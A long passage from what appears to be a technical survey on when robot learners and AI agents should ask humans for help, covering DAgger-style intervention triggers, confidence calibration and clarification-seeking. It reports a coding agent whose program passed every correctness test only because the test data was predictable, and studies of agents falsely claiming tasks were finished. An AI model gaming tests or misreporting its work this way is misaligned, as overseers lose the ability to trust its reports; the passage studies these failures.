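EnsembleDAgger also has a distance rule, which requires the mean action to be close to the expert's. Checking this requires the expert's action, so the rule suits supervised training better than an agent working alone. In tests on a simulated running robot, Menda and colleagues trained a better learner with the variance rule alone than with the distance rule alone, for the same loss of safety during training. They argue that unfamiliar situations are more likely to be dangerous because experts avoid danger.

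The threshold is hard to choose. Kobayashi (2025) notes in *CubeDAgger* that designers tend to set it wrongly because they can't know in advance how widely the networks' proposals will spread. CubeDAgger adds a penalty during training that keeps each network's distance from the expert's action within the chosen threshold. It also blends the expert's action with the networks' proposals, because a sudden change of control can make a moving robot unstable. With this method, a four-legged robot learned to scoop up balls with a net after 30 minutes of interaction. However, the expert supplies actions throughout, so the blending smooths handovers but doesn't reduce how often they happen.

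### The agent would act differently from the expert

SafeDAgger, a method by Zhang and Cho, trains a second network to predict whether the first network's action would be far from the expert's. The training examples include the expert's actions, so the system can calculate the squared difference for each one. If the first network would steer at 5 degrees and the expert at 12, the squared difference is 49, which counts as unsafe under a threshold of 25. The second network learns to predict from the camera image whether a situation is unsafe, so the system can call the expert without first knowing the expert's action. In a racing simulator, with a program as the expert, SafeDAgger needed far fewer queries than DAgger and produced a driver that crashed less.

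A single threshold can make control switch repeatedly between the learner and the expert. Suppose the learner hands over whenever the difference between its action and the expert's is above 10, and the differences over five steps are 12, 9, 11, 8 and 3. The expert gets control at the first step, loses it at the second, and does the same at the third and fourth. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) fixed this with two thresholds. If the learner hands over above 10 but takes control back only below 4, the expert steps in once and stays until the difference drops to 3. While the expert is in control, the system can measure the difference from the expert's real actions instead of predicting it.

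Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the expert as

burden = *L* × *C* + *D*,

where *C* is the number of switches in either direction, *L* is the time each switch takes, and *D* is the number of actions the expert performs, each taking one unit of time. Ten interventions of two actions each cost 20*L* + 20, while two interventions of ten actions each cost 4*L* + 20. If the expert needs 30 units to put down other work and walk over, that is 620 against 140 for the same number of actions. On three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger, with no loss of performance.

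The same group then questioned whether a difference in actions is the right measure. A robot hand moving through empty space can differ a lot from the expert without harm, but a small difference matters when it is about to grip something. Measuring unfamiliarity isn't enough either, since a narrow gap can be familiar to a robot and still hard to get through. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines two tests. Novelty is the variance among several networks, as in EnsembleDAgger. Risk is 1 minus the estimated probability that the robot will reach its goal from its current state, with later successes counting for less. The robot asks for help if either is above its threshold. The risk test is a confidence threshold, so ThriftyDAgger uses both divergence and confidence triggers.

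The designer sets both thresholds through a budget, the share of steps at which the robot may ask. With a budget of 1% and 1,000 past situations, the novelty threshold falls just below the ten highest novelty scores, and the risk threshold is set the same way from the risk scores. In one test with this budget, novelty triggered a request at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, together nearly twice the budget. A budget is easier to choose than a variance, but it doesn't account for how often the robot needs help. A robot that fails often gets thresholds at the same percentile of its past scores as one that rarely fails. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the method works only as well as its estimates of novelty and risk.

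ThriftyDAgger's main test was a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. In HG-DAgger, a comparison method, a person watches and decides when to step in. The counts of interventions and human actions are averages over successful training attempts.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Success alone after training | Success with help after training |
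|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 19.8 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13.2 | 48% | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20.3 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 43.6 | 73% | 20 of 20 |

Without either the novelty test or the risk test, ThriftyDAgger's unassisted success rate fell to 49%. But its interventions were long, and it collected more than twice as many human actions per attempt as HG-DAgger, so some of its advantage may come from having more examples rather than from asking at better moments.

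The user study is harder to explain that way. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch the robots all the time, so they didn't play.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
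| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, people did less work and the robots completed more tasks. It even did better than human-initiated intervention, in which people watched the robots constantly and decided when to step in, probably because it is hard to watch three robots at once. The study compared human-initiated intervention with several methods in which the robot asks for help, but it did not test checks on a fixed schedule.

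*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) returns to predicting disagreement with the expert, but updates the predictor continually as the learner improves. The predictor is trained to give scores near +1 to the learner's actions that differ from the expert's, and near −1 to the expert's own actions. Training also spreads these scores back to earlier situations, so the learner can ask for help before it gets into trouble. In a driving simulator, with up to 2,000 steps of expert help for each method, the new method completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 60% for EnsembleDAgger. It completed 57% when scores were not spread back. The expert was a neural network that completed 84% of drives itself, and no people took part.

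### The world doesn't match the prediction

An agent can also predict the result of an action and check whether it appears. Suppose the purchasing agent submits an order and expects a confirmation page. It is 95% sure that it filled in the form correctly. A correct form produces a confirmation 99% of the time, and a faulty one only 10% of the time. If no confirmation appears, the probability that the form was correct becomes

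(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.17.

One missing page has cut the agent's confidence from 95% to 17%. Its picture of the situation is probably wrong, and if it submits the form again, it may order twice. When the prediction is a number, the agent can divide the gap between forecast and observation by its usual forecasting error. If it expected a total of 1,040 and sees 1,100, and its forecasts are usually off by about 10, the gap is six times the usual error. A rule might require the agent to ask for feedback when the gap reaches three times the usual error.

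For agents that operate phones and computers, mismatches of this kind include pop-ups, lost connections and crashes. *VeriOS* trained an agent to ask questions, and on screens with such anomalies it got 84% of steps right, compared with 59% for the best existing agent.

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, built a trigger around the expectation that a task should move forward. A separate model looks at the camera images and estimates how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The robot calls a person in two cases:

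- Progress falls almost steadily over the last 75 readings, by at least 0.05. This happens when the robot drops an object.
- Progress shows no upward trend over the last 225 readings. This happens when the robot keeps missing its grip.

To measure the trend, the system ranks the readings by size and correlates the ranks with time. Readings of 0.62, 0.58, 0.51, 0.44 and 0.30 fall at every step, which gives a correlation of −1. Readings of 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.50 give −0.5. The first rule requires a correlation below −0.9, but the second rule requires only a correlation below 0, so the second set of readings would count as a stall.

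On four tasks with a real robot arm, the robots that learned from these interventions succeeded in 80%, 40%, 45% and 90% of attempts, compared with 55%, 25%, 50% and 80% with ThriftyDAgger. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so a gap of 5 or 10 points is one or two attempts. Li and colleagues also saw ThriftyDAgger often call for help during attempts that were going well, which their own method rarely did.

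The drawback is that the agent detects the problem only after something has gone wrong. Li and colleagues say that their robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before it asks for help, which limits the method where failures are dangerous or hard to undo. Likewise, the purchasing agent can notice a missing confirmation only after it has tried to place the order.

The agent also has to be able to see the mismatch. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe a coding agent that had to speed up a database. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the agent wrote a program that regenerated the values on request instead of storing them. The program ran six times as fast and passed every correctness test. The results matched expectations exactly because the mismatch would appear only with real customers' data.

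#### Learning from surprising answers

The observation can also be a person's answer. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a robot that knows how to reach its goal but not which side effects people mind, such as breaking a vase on the way. It sorts situations into groups, asks about a few from each, and then measures how far the answers differ from what it had believed. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

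D(P‖Q) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> P(*x*) log(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)),

where P(*x*) is the probability of outcome *x* according to the feedback and Q(*x*) is its probability in the robot's earlier model. The ratio shows how badly the model underestimated or overestimated each outcome, and the sum gives more weight to outcomes that the feedback makes likely. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same.

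Suppose the robot believed that 10% of its actions were harmful in each of two groups of situations. Feedback puts the share at 80% near vases and 20% in open corridors. Using natural logarithms, the divergence near vases is

0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36.

For corridors, the divergence is about 0.04. The robot divides its next questions in proportion to the divergence, so 29 out of 30 would be about vases and one would be about corridors. If the robot had considered harm near vases impossible, its predicted probability Q would be zero there and the divergence would be infinite, so a designer has to keep every predicted probability slightly above zero.

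The robot also chooses whether to request approval of an action, a correction or a full demonstration, depending on how informative each has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond. The printed formula divides by the information gained, which would favour the least informative kind of feedback, contrary to the paper's description. In four simulated settings, the method avoided side effects about as well as the alternatives or better. Whenever the simulated person answered, the answer was immediate and accurate. The robot needs some answers before it can calculate this divergence, so the measure can only guide later questions.

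### Different readings of the instructions lead to different results

The purchasing agent doesn't know the deadline, so its observations may all look normal. It can still test whether the deadline matters by simulating the purchase under each plausible date and checking whether its choice of supplier changes. As before, the cheapest supplier delivers in ten weeks and the next cheapest in three.

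| Possible deadlines | Choice under the earlier date | Choice under the later date | Do the choices differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 12 weeks | Three-week supplier | Ten-week supplier | Yes |
| 4 or 8 weeks | Three-week supplier | Three-week supplier | No |
| 11 or 15 weeks | Ten-week supplier | Ten-week supplier | No |

The simplest rule is to ask whenever the choices differ, which here happens only in the top row.

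That rule would have the agent ask even when the suppliers' prices differ by almost nothing. To avoid this, the agent can compare the worst outcome of each choice. Suppose again that a late delivery costs 100, a question costs 5, and the three-week supplier charges 40 more. The worst outcome is overpaying by 40 if the agent orders from the three-week supplier, and a late delivery if it orders from the ten-week supplier. The agent can therefore limit its loss to 40 by choosing the three-week supplier, but that is more than the cost of a question, so it should ask. If the price difference were 2, it could limit its loss to 2, and it should order from the three-week supplier without asking.

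Unlike the value of information, this calculation needs no probabilities, so it is useful when the agent's probability estimates are poor. But it can be too cautious. If there is only a 1% chance that the goods must arrive within four weeks, ordering from the ten-week supplier has an expected loss of 1, but the agent must still ask under this rule.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) does something similar with robots. A control program proposes several movements, the system predicts the outcome of each, and a model that handles images and text checks the outcomes against the instruction. Conformal prediction, the method behind KnowNo, determines which outcomes remain plausible. If several do, the robot can ask the user what they meant. If none does, the robot can't carry out the instruction even with clarification, so it asks for more training.

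Comparing predictions works only if the agent thinks of the rival readings. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an instruction to "prioritize VIP traffic", which a networking team and a billing team may understand differently. An agent that considers only the networking team's reading will find nothing to compare. Sometimes the user hasn't thought of the alternative either, and may not realise that large refunds need approval until an agent has paid one out. Recognising the options also doesn't guarantee that the agent will act correctly. On screens with several valid choices, *VeriOS*'s trained agent got 48% of steps right, compared with 24% for the best existing agent. It did far better on other kinds of screen.

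### What divergence adds and what it costs

Unlike a low confidence score, divergence between predictions can show the agent what may be wrong, not only that something may be. The agent can then ask a better question, such as "I need the delivery date, because the choice between these two suppliers depends on it" instead of "I am 60% sure, please check". Divergence can also reveal a problem when each prediction looks confident on its own. The agent doesn't need a calibrated probability, though someone still has to decide how much divergence is too much.

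Predictions can diverge even when each one is safe. Menda and colleagues assume that the expert has one main way of handling each situation, but suppose two networks have learned to pass an obstacle at 20 degrees to the left and two at 20 degrees to the right. The variance is 400, far above the threshold in the steering example, although either route is safe. The average of the four predictions would steer straight into the obstacle.

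The comparisons also differ in how much computing they need and in how early they can give a warning.

| Comparison | Extra computation | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|
| Several models | Training and running every model | Before the action |
| Learner and expert | One extra model | Before the action |
| Prediction and observation | One forecast per action | After the action |
| Rival readings | One simulation per reading | Before the action |

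Five models need roughly five times as much computation as one, and Cai and colleagues say that training a whole set slows learning. The number of simulations can grow even faster. Three unclear facts with two possible values each give eight combinations, and ten give 1,024, so an agent can simulate only the combinations that seem most likely to change its choice. Even one forecast per action can be slow if a large model makes it. On real robots, Li and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter progress model only every fourth step.

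### When the models agree on the wrong action

Variance across a committee of networks doesn't reveal an error that they all share. If the car in front suddenly swerves and the correct angle is 20 degrees, the four networks that proposed 4, 5, 5 and 6 degrees are all at least 14 degrees off, but their variance is still 0.5 and the learner keeps control. Cai and colleagues show a similar case from a driving simulator, in which the car ahead turned sharply and a human would have intervened, but the variance stayed low. Later in training, the variance rule triggered a request for help on a curve that the learner could already handle. They argue that low variance makes a learner less likely to ask for help in situations it meets often, even if it behaves wrongly there.

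Xue, An and Yan also say in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* that a dangerous region may show low uncertainty once the learner has visited it a few times. This is plausible, because the networks learn from the same visits and grow more alike. But the paper's evidence is thin, consisting of a single drive in which the car was heading the wrong way and the uncertainty rule gave little reason to ask. The paper explains this by saying that uncertainty reflects how complicated the surroundings are, rather than by pointing to repeated visits.

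Language models can miss the same problem because they read the same inputs. Krentsel and colleagues warn that adding more reviewing agents can't remove a risk if all of them read the same incomplete documents. If three agents check a purchase order that omits the deadline, all three may approve the supplier that takes ten weeks to deliver.

One remedy is to train the trigger on evidence of when the agent needed help. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a trained predictor of uncertainty worked better than the entropy of a robot's action probabilities, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible actions.

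Xue and colleagues train a gate, separate from the learning agent, on people's feedback. When the gate triggers a request for help, the person says whether the request was justified, takes control for a few steps, and says whether this went better than their previous turn. The gate learns from these answers to estimate the long-term value of handing over control and of letting the agent continue, and it triggers a request when handing over has the higher value. The agent is penalized for each action just before a handover, so it learns to avoid situations that call for one. It doesn't copy the person, who may drive badly.

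To measure how much the gate contributed, Xue and colleagues replaced it with an ensemble's disagreement and kept the rest of the system. They tested the change on three simulated walking and running robots, using programs in place of people. With ensemble disagreement, the average scores fell from 94 to 81, from 118 to 18 and from 87 to 22. This is the clearest evidence here that disagreement can be a poor guide to when a learner needs help.

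They also tested the full system with students who had little or no experience of the driving simulator, and added random delays to the controls. The trained system completed 40% of test drives, compared with none for EnsembleDAgger and 17% and 19% for two methods in which people watched throughout. The students were involved in 7,900 of the 20,000 training steps, compared with 17,300 for EnsembleDAgger. They rated the concentration required at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 4.5 and 4.7 for the methods with constant watching. EnsembleDAgger had completed 60% of drives in Cai and colleagues' test, where the helper was a skilled neural network. The two tests differ in other ways too, but a method that learns by copying its helper is likely to do worse when the helper is a beginner.

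Even a gate trained on feedback gets more information about needless requests than about missed ones, because people rate the requests it makes but don't directly rate the moments when it should have asked and didn't. To find those moments, someone has to check the agent's work at times the gate didn't choose.

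## Does an agent's confidence reveal its mistakes in time?

An agent can ask about a mistake in time only if its confidence signal changes while a person can still act. A good AUROC on finished tasks therefore doesn't show that the signal can trigger useful requests. Several studies from 2026 also measured confidence before and during the task.

### Confidence halfway through a search

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five models 646 hard research questions from three collections. The models had between 27 billion and a trillion parameters, and their open weights let the researchers read their token probabilities. Each model tried each question eight times. In each attempt, it could search the web and open pages up to 80 times, and it stated its confidence at every step.

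At the last step, stated confidence separated failures from successes well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and all stayed below 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Token probabilities did no better than stated confidence. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals didn't help.

The proposed explanation is path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

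| Step | What the agent did | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for a headmaster who became an ambassador | 70% |
| 2 | Reworded the search | 65% |
| 3 | Switched to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switched again, combining the Nobel Prize and the ambassador | 55% |
| 5 | Opened the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Looked for Nobel laureates among his school's former pupils | 90% |
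| 7 | Confirmed the answer, which was right | 95% |

If the agent had been required to ask for help whenever its confidence was below 60%, it would have asked a person at step 4, one step before it found the right man. Its early confidence scores were for searches it then abandoned. On BrowseComp, the collection this question comes from, agents switched direction in 87% of attempts, and 8.5 times per attempt on average. For one model, AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57 just before the last switch and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it, across easy, medium and hard questions. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the attempt, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of settling on a direction from that of having nearly finished.

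The wording of the prompt matters too. In the main experiment, Li, Yu and colleagues asked the agent how likely the current step was to bring back useful information. They also tested one model on two of the collections with two prompts that asked whether the current path would lead to the right answer, and again found that confidence was a weak signal midway through and a strong one at the end. Neither prompt asked whether the agent would succeed by *any* path, including one it hadn't tried yet, which is what a manager would want to know.

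Suppose the agent raises an alarm whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold. *Precision* is then the share of alarms that concern real failures, and *recall* is the share of failures that set off an alarm.

| When the agent checks | Alarm below | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 68% | 62% |
| Halfway | 90% | 64% | 96% |
| At the end | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| At the end | 90% | 88% | 76% |

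On average 62% of attempts failed, so an alarm on every attempt would have had a precision of 62%. The halfway rules barely improve on that.

The researchers then compared two ways of acting on low confidence. In one, the agent pauses to rethink its plan whenever its confidence falls below 80%. In the other, it finishes the task, then starts again if its final confidence is below 90%, treating its earlier answer as probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting produced more correct answers with both models and on all three collections.

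Both methods are automatic. A person can supply a fact that the agent would never reach by rethinking, so the result doesn't show that agents should save their questions for the end. The agent can also restart safely here because a web search changes nothing. The purchasing agent can't restart after placing an order, but it can choose a supplier, state its confidence and ask before ordering.

### Coding tasks and trained confidence

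An agent's confidence midway through a task may be more informative when its actions leave lasting changes, because these make it harder to change direction. Li, Yu and colleagues ran three of their models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and found that confidence halfway through an attempt had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. Agents switched direction in half of these attempts.

Results from another set of coding tasks are much less encouraging. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of the time on 100 tasks that involved changing real software. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. Halfway through, the AUROCs were 0.51, 0.52 and 0.64. They were no better overall after the work was finished, at 0.51, 0.55 and 0.58. The estimates fell as the work went on,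 from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5, but about as much for successes as for failures. A fixed threshold would have produced more and more requests without directing them to the attempts that needed help.

It isn't clear why final confidence worked so well for research questions and so badly here. In the research tasks the agent rated its own work, whereas here a separate copy judged the work and couldn't run any tests. The tasks and models also differed, and 100 tasks leave wide margins of error.

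Another model can sometimes judge an attempt better partway through than the agent itself can. When Li, Yu and colleagues had a newer model look for repeated failed searches in another model's BrowseComp attempts, its AUROC at the halfway point was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence did better, with 0.93 against 0.81. A model's internal activity can also help predict success, if researchers can read it. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that methods using internal activity predicted success better than methods using only observable outputs in all nine combinations of model and task environment.

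Training can also improve early confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model make six attempts at each household task in a text-based simulation and rewarded it for confidence that matched the eventual result. If *c* is the stated confidence at a step, and *Y* is 1 for an attempt that succeeds and 0 for one that fails, the basic reward is

1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

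On average this is highest when *c* equals the true probability of success. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward.

The improvement came mainly from recognising hard tasks. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, with no reliable change. In a second environment, training raised this same-task AUROC by 0.07 early in the attempt. A signal that recognises hard tasks can help a manager decide which purchases to give the agent, but it is little help in deciding when to intervene in a purchase already under way.

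A signal can also seem to predict failure just because failing attempts take longer. In Hathidara's recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and output length had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.86 in two environments, compared with 0.68 and 0.72 for the trained confidence. A designer might get much of the same warning from a simple step limit.

### How much agents overestimate themselves

A threshold also needs confidence values of roughly the right size, and agents usually set them too high on hard tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found these averages after the coding work was finished:

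| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Across all the models and methods tested, 62% of the confidence estimates for failing tasks were 70% or higher. An agent that asked for feedback only when its confidence was below 70% would have missed those failures.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, overestimated by 38 and 41 points on the same two sets. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

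Overconfidence is a smaller problem on easy work. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six recent models on reading charts, and five answered at least 94% of the questions correctly. Four of those five were slightly underconfident, while GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98% and got 97% right. The sixth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, stated 98% and got 84%. In a harder test, models had to link facts from several documents in a cluttered folder. They got between 38% and 71% right on the questions with the most links, and Sánchez warns that models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong.

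*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models became less overconfident as they learned from results, but all remained somewhat overconfident. Reasoning models were no better than others at predicting their own success.

Kaddour and colleagues got lower and more realistic estimates by telling the reviewing copy of the model to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct. In one task, a reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. It gave the fix a 25% chance, and the fix did fail. On average, the instruction reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, it lowered the estimates for good and bad work by the same amount, as subtracting a constant would,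 so the ranking didn't improve. For the other two models, it lowered the estimates more for bad work, though chance could explain the difference.

Some agents announce that they have finished a task when they haven't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agent falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures where only it could change the records, but in only 3% of failures in a telecom setting where the customer could act too. Language models acting as judges were poor at spotting the false claims, with AUROCs of at most 0.65, apparently because confident closing words misled them. A simple detector trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data.

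### Different models, different thresholds

Two models with the same chance of being right may still make different decisions about asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured this with eight models and four main tasks:

- whether a guest would keep a hotel booking
- whether a lender would approve a loan
- whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

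Each model made a prediction, then chose either to act on it or to pass the case to a person. The right answers came from records of real decisions, so no person handled the cases. The researchers also told the model how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. This let them see how the model's choices changed with a known accuracy.

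The implicit threshold, estimated as the accuracy at which a model would escalate half its cases, was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, so they would tend to escalate cases even when certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold.

These prompts didn't mention costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. By the cost rule, 53% suits a request that costs about half as much as an error, and 91% suits one that costs about a tenth as much. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would unintentionally change how much risk its agent takes.

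Without the accuracy figures, the models had to estimate how often they were right, and they overestimated it in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case. On average, GPT-5-mini put its accuracy at 80% when it was 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of comment.

The researchers next told two models that an error was four times as bad as a request, which makes 75% the right confidence threshold for acting. They counted how often each model made the better choice between acting and passing the case on.

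| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples helped even more. The examples took the accuracy from the prompt, calculated the expected penalty for an error and compared it with the penalty for asking. Afterwards the model made the right choice almost every time, even for films, which weren't in its training examples. When the accuracy was removed from the prompt, the share of right choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it hadn't learned to estimate its accuracy and made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time, because the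 made-up figures were so close to the threshold.

### Doubt about the request

A low confidence score doesn't show whether the task is hard or the instruction is vague, and the agent should ask the user only if the instruction is vague.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has agents give two scores at every step. *Action confidence* is the estimated chance that the next action will help. *Request uncertainty* runs from 0 for a complete instruction to 1 for one that lacks critical details, and the agent must ask when this score reaches 0.5. To test this, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in an online shop and a simulated household. If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full instruction.

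The results use F1, a combined measure of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks on every task finds all the vague instructions, but half its questions are unnecessary, so its recall is 1, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. The other rows are averages over five models.

| Method | F1, online shop | F1, household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
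| One score, with earlier scores kept in memory | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate scores | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Asking on every task | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Separating the scores clearly helped, but its F1 score was only slightly higher than that of constant asking on household tasks, and lower on shop tasks. F1 doesn't count correct decisions not to ask, so the share of correct decisions is a fairer test. By that measure, the separate scores averaged 68% on household tasks and 49%, no better than a coin toss, on shop tasks. The best model on shop tasks, GLM-4.7, decided correctly in 72% of them.

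The threshold's effect again depended on the model. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 in the household setting, the share of vague instructions that GPT-5.1 caught fell from 48% to 4%, while DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.88.

The extra scores also seemed to distract the agents. Average task success across all benchmarks fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with separate scores. Matsnev noticed that agents in failed attempts often reasoned at length about whether the instruction was vague and then gave little thought to the action.

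### When failures are rare

A signal that works well on hard research questions can produce mostly needless requests on routine work. Take the final-step rule from *Last Step Matters* that raises an alarm below 90% confidence. It caught 76% of failures, and its precision of 88% implies that it also flagged about 17% of successes. If *f* is the share of tasks that fail, the share of requests that concern real failures is

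0.76*f* / (0.76*f* + 0.17(1 − *f*)).

Suppose the purchasing agent has a signal with the same two rates and handles 1,000 purchases. To keep the example simple, every request about a purchase that would have gone right counts as needless.

| Purchases that would fail | Failures caught | Needless requests | Needless share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 471 | 64 | 12% |
| 200 | 152 | 135 | 47% |
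| 20 | 15 | 166 | 92% |

The signal is equally good in every row, and its AUROC would be the same. The last row has far more successes that the signal can flag by mistake.

Those needless requests may still be worth making. In the last row, the manager answers 181 requests to prevent 15 failures, or about 12 per failure. If the manager's answers are always right, asking is worthwhile when preventing a failure matters more than the time it takes to answer about 12 requests. That might be true of a late delivery that stops a factory, but probably not of the wrong brand of paper. The calculation fails if so many needless requests make the manager careless.

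The problem is worse if the agent can ask at every step of a long task, because even a low false-alarm rate per step can produce several needless requests before the first useful one.

### People disagree about when to interrupt

So far, a request has counted as right if it concerned a task that failed or an instruction that lacked something. Some researchers instead ask people to mark the moments when someone should have stepped in, and test whether a trigger finds the same moments. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, did this for a coding agent that took 56 actions to fix a bug. The paper examined four types of trigger:

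- a level of simulated "frustration", which a program calculated from the agent's actions and errors
- a sudden rise in that level, or a pattern such as repeating a failed command
- words in the agent's reasoning that suggested doubt or going in circles
- a language model that judged each action.

Triggers based on the simulated emotions fired on 39% to 83% of actions in five runs. Once frustration passed its threshold, it stayed above it. The paper first interpreted this as a sign that agents don't recover from difficulty, but a later correction attributed it to the program, which had no rule that could lower frustration and didn't let it fade with time. The firing rates are still valid, but they can't be used to judge how agents recover.

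The language-model judges also did poorly. The smallest never called for an intervention. The paper's summary reports F1 scores of about 0.17 to 0.40 for the larger ones, but its detailed results show only 0.09 to 0.22. Each score depends on one or two correct alarms, so repeating a test could change it a great deal.

The people were hardly more consistent. Three trained annotators used the same written instructions and flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions. All three never flagged the same action. Modgil measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

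α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The annotators' agreement score was 1 − 0.2738/0.2874, or about 0.05, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They also disagreed about whether the agent should pause, reconsider its approach or explain what it was unsure about.

A trigger's score therefore depends on which annotator it is compared with. A trigger that flagged exactly the same actions as the first annotator would have an F1 of only 0.43 against the second and 0.26 against the third, with three shared flags in each case. The second and third annotators had no flags in common, so a trigger that copied either one would score zero against the other. Tuning a trigger to one annotator mostly teaches it that person's habits.

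The disagreement may be less serious than it looks, because people and detectors pointed to roughly the same stretch of the run, between actions 29 and 50. A question at action 33 might have helped as much as one at action 36, but exact matching counts them as different answers. The evidence also comes from three people and a single run, in which the agent eventually fixed the bug.

Modgil suggests collecting labels from many annotators and treating them as a distribution, so that a moment flagged by seven people out of ten counts for more than one flagged by two. Designers could also train triggers on task outcomes, as Hathidara did, because whether a task failed doesn't depend on an annotator's opinion. But they still wouldn't know at which step asking a question would have prevented the failure.

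## When is an answer worth most, and do agents ask then?

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested when a question would have prevented a failure. They supplied the answer at different steps and compared the results, using 84 tasks whose instructions left something out and more than 6,000 runs with four models. The tasks came from MCP-Atlas, which has short tasks that call for software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which has faults to repair in real software.

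The missing information was of four kinds:

- the goal, such as the format of the result
- an input, such as which table holds the data
- a constraint, such as a rule or a limit
- context, meaning background knowledge.

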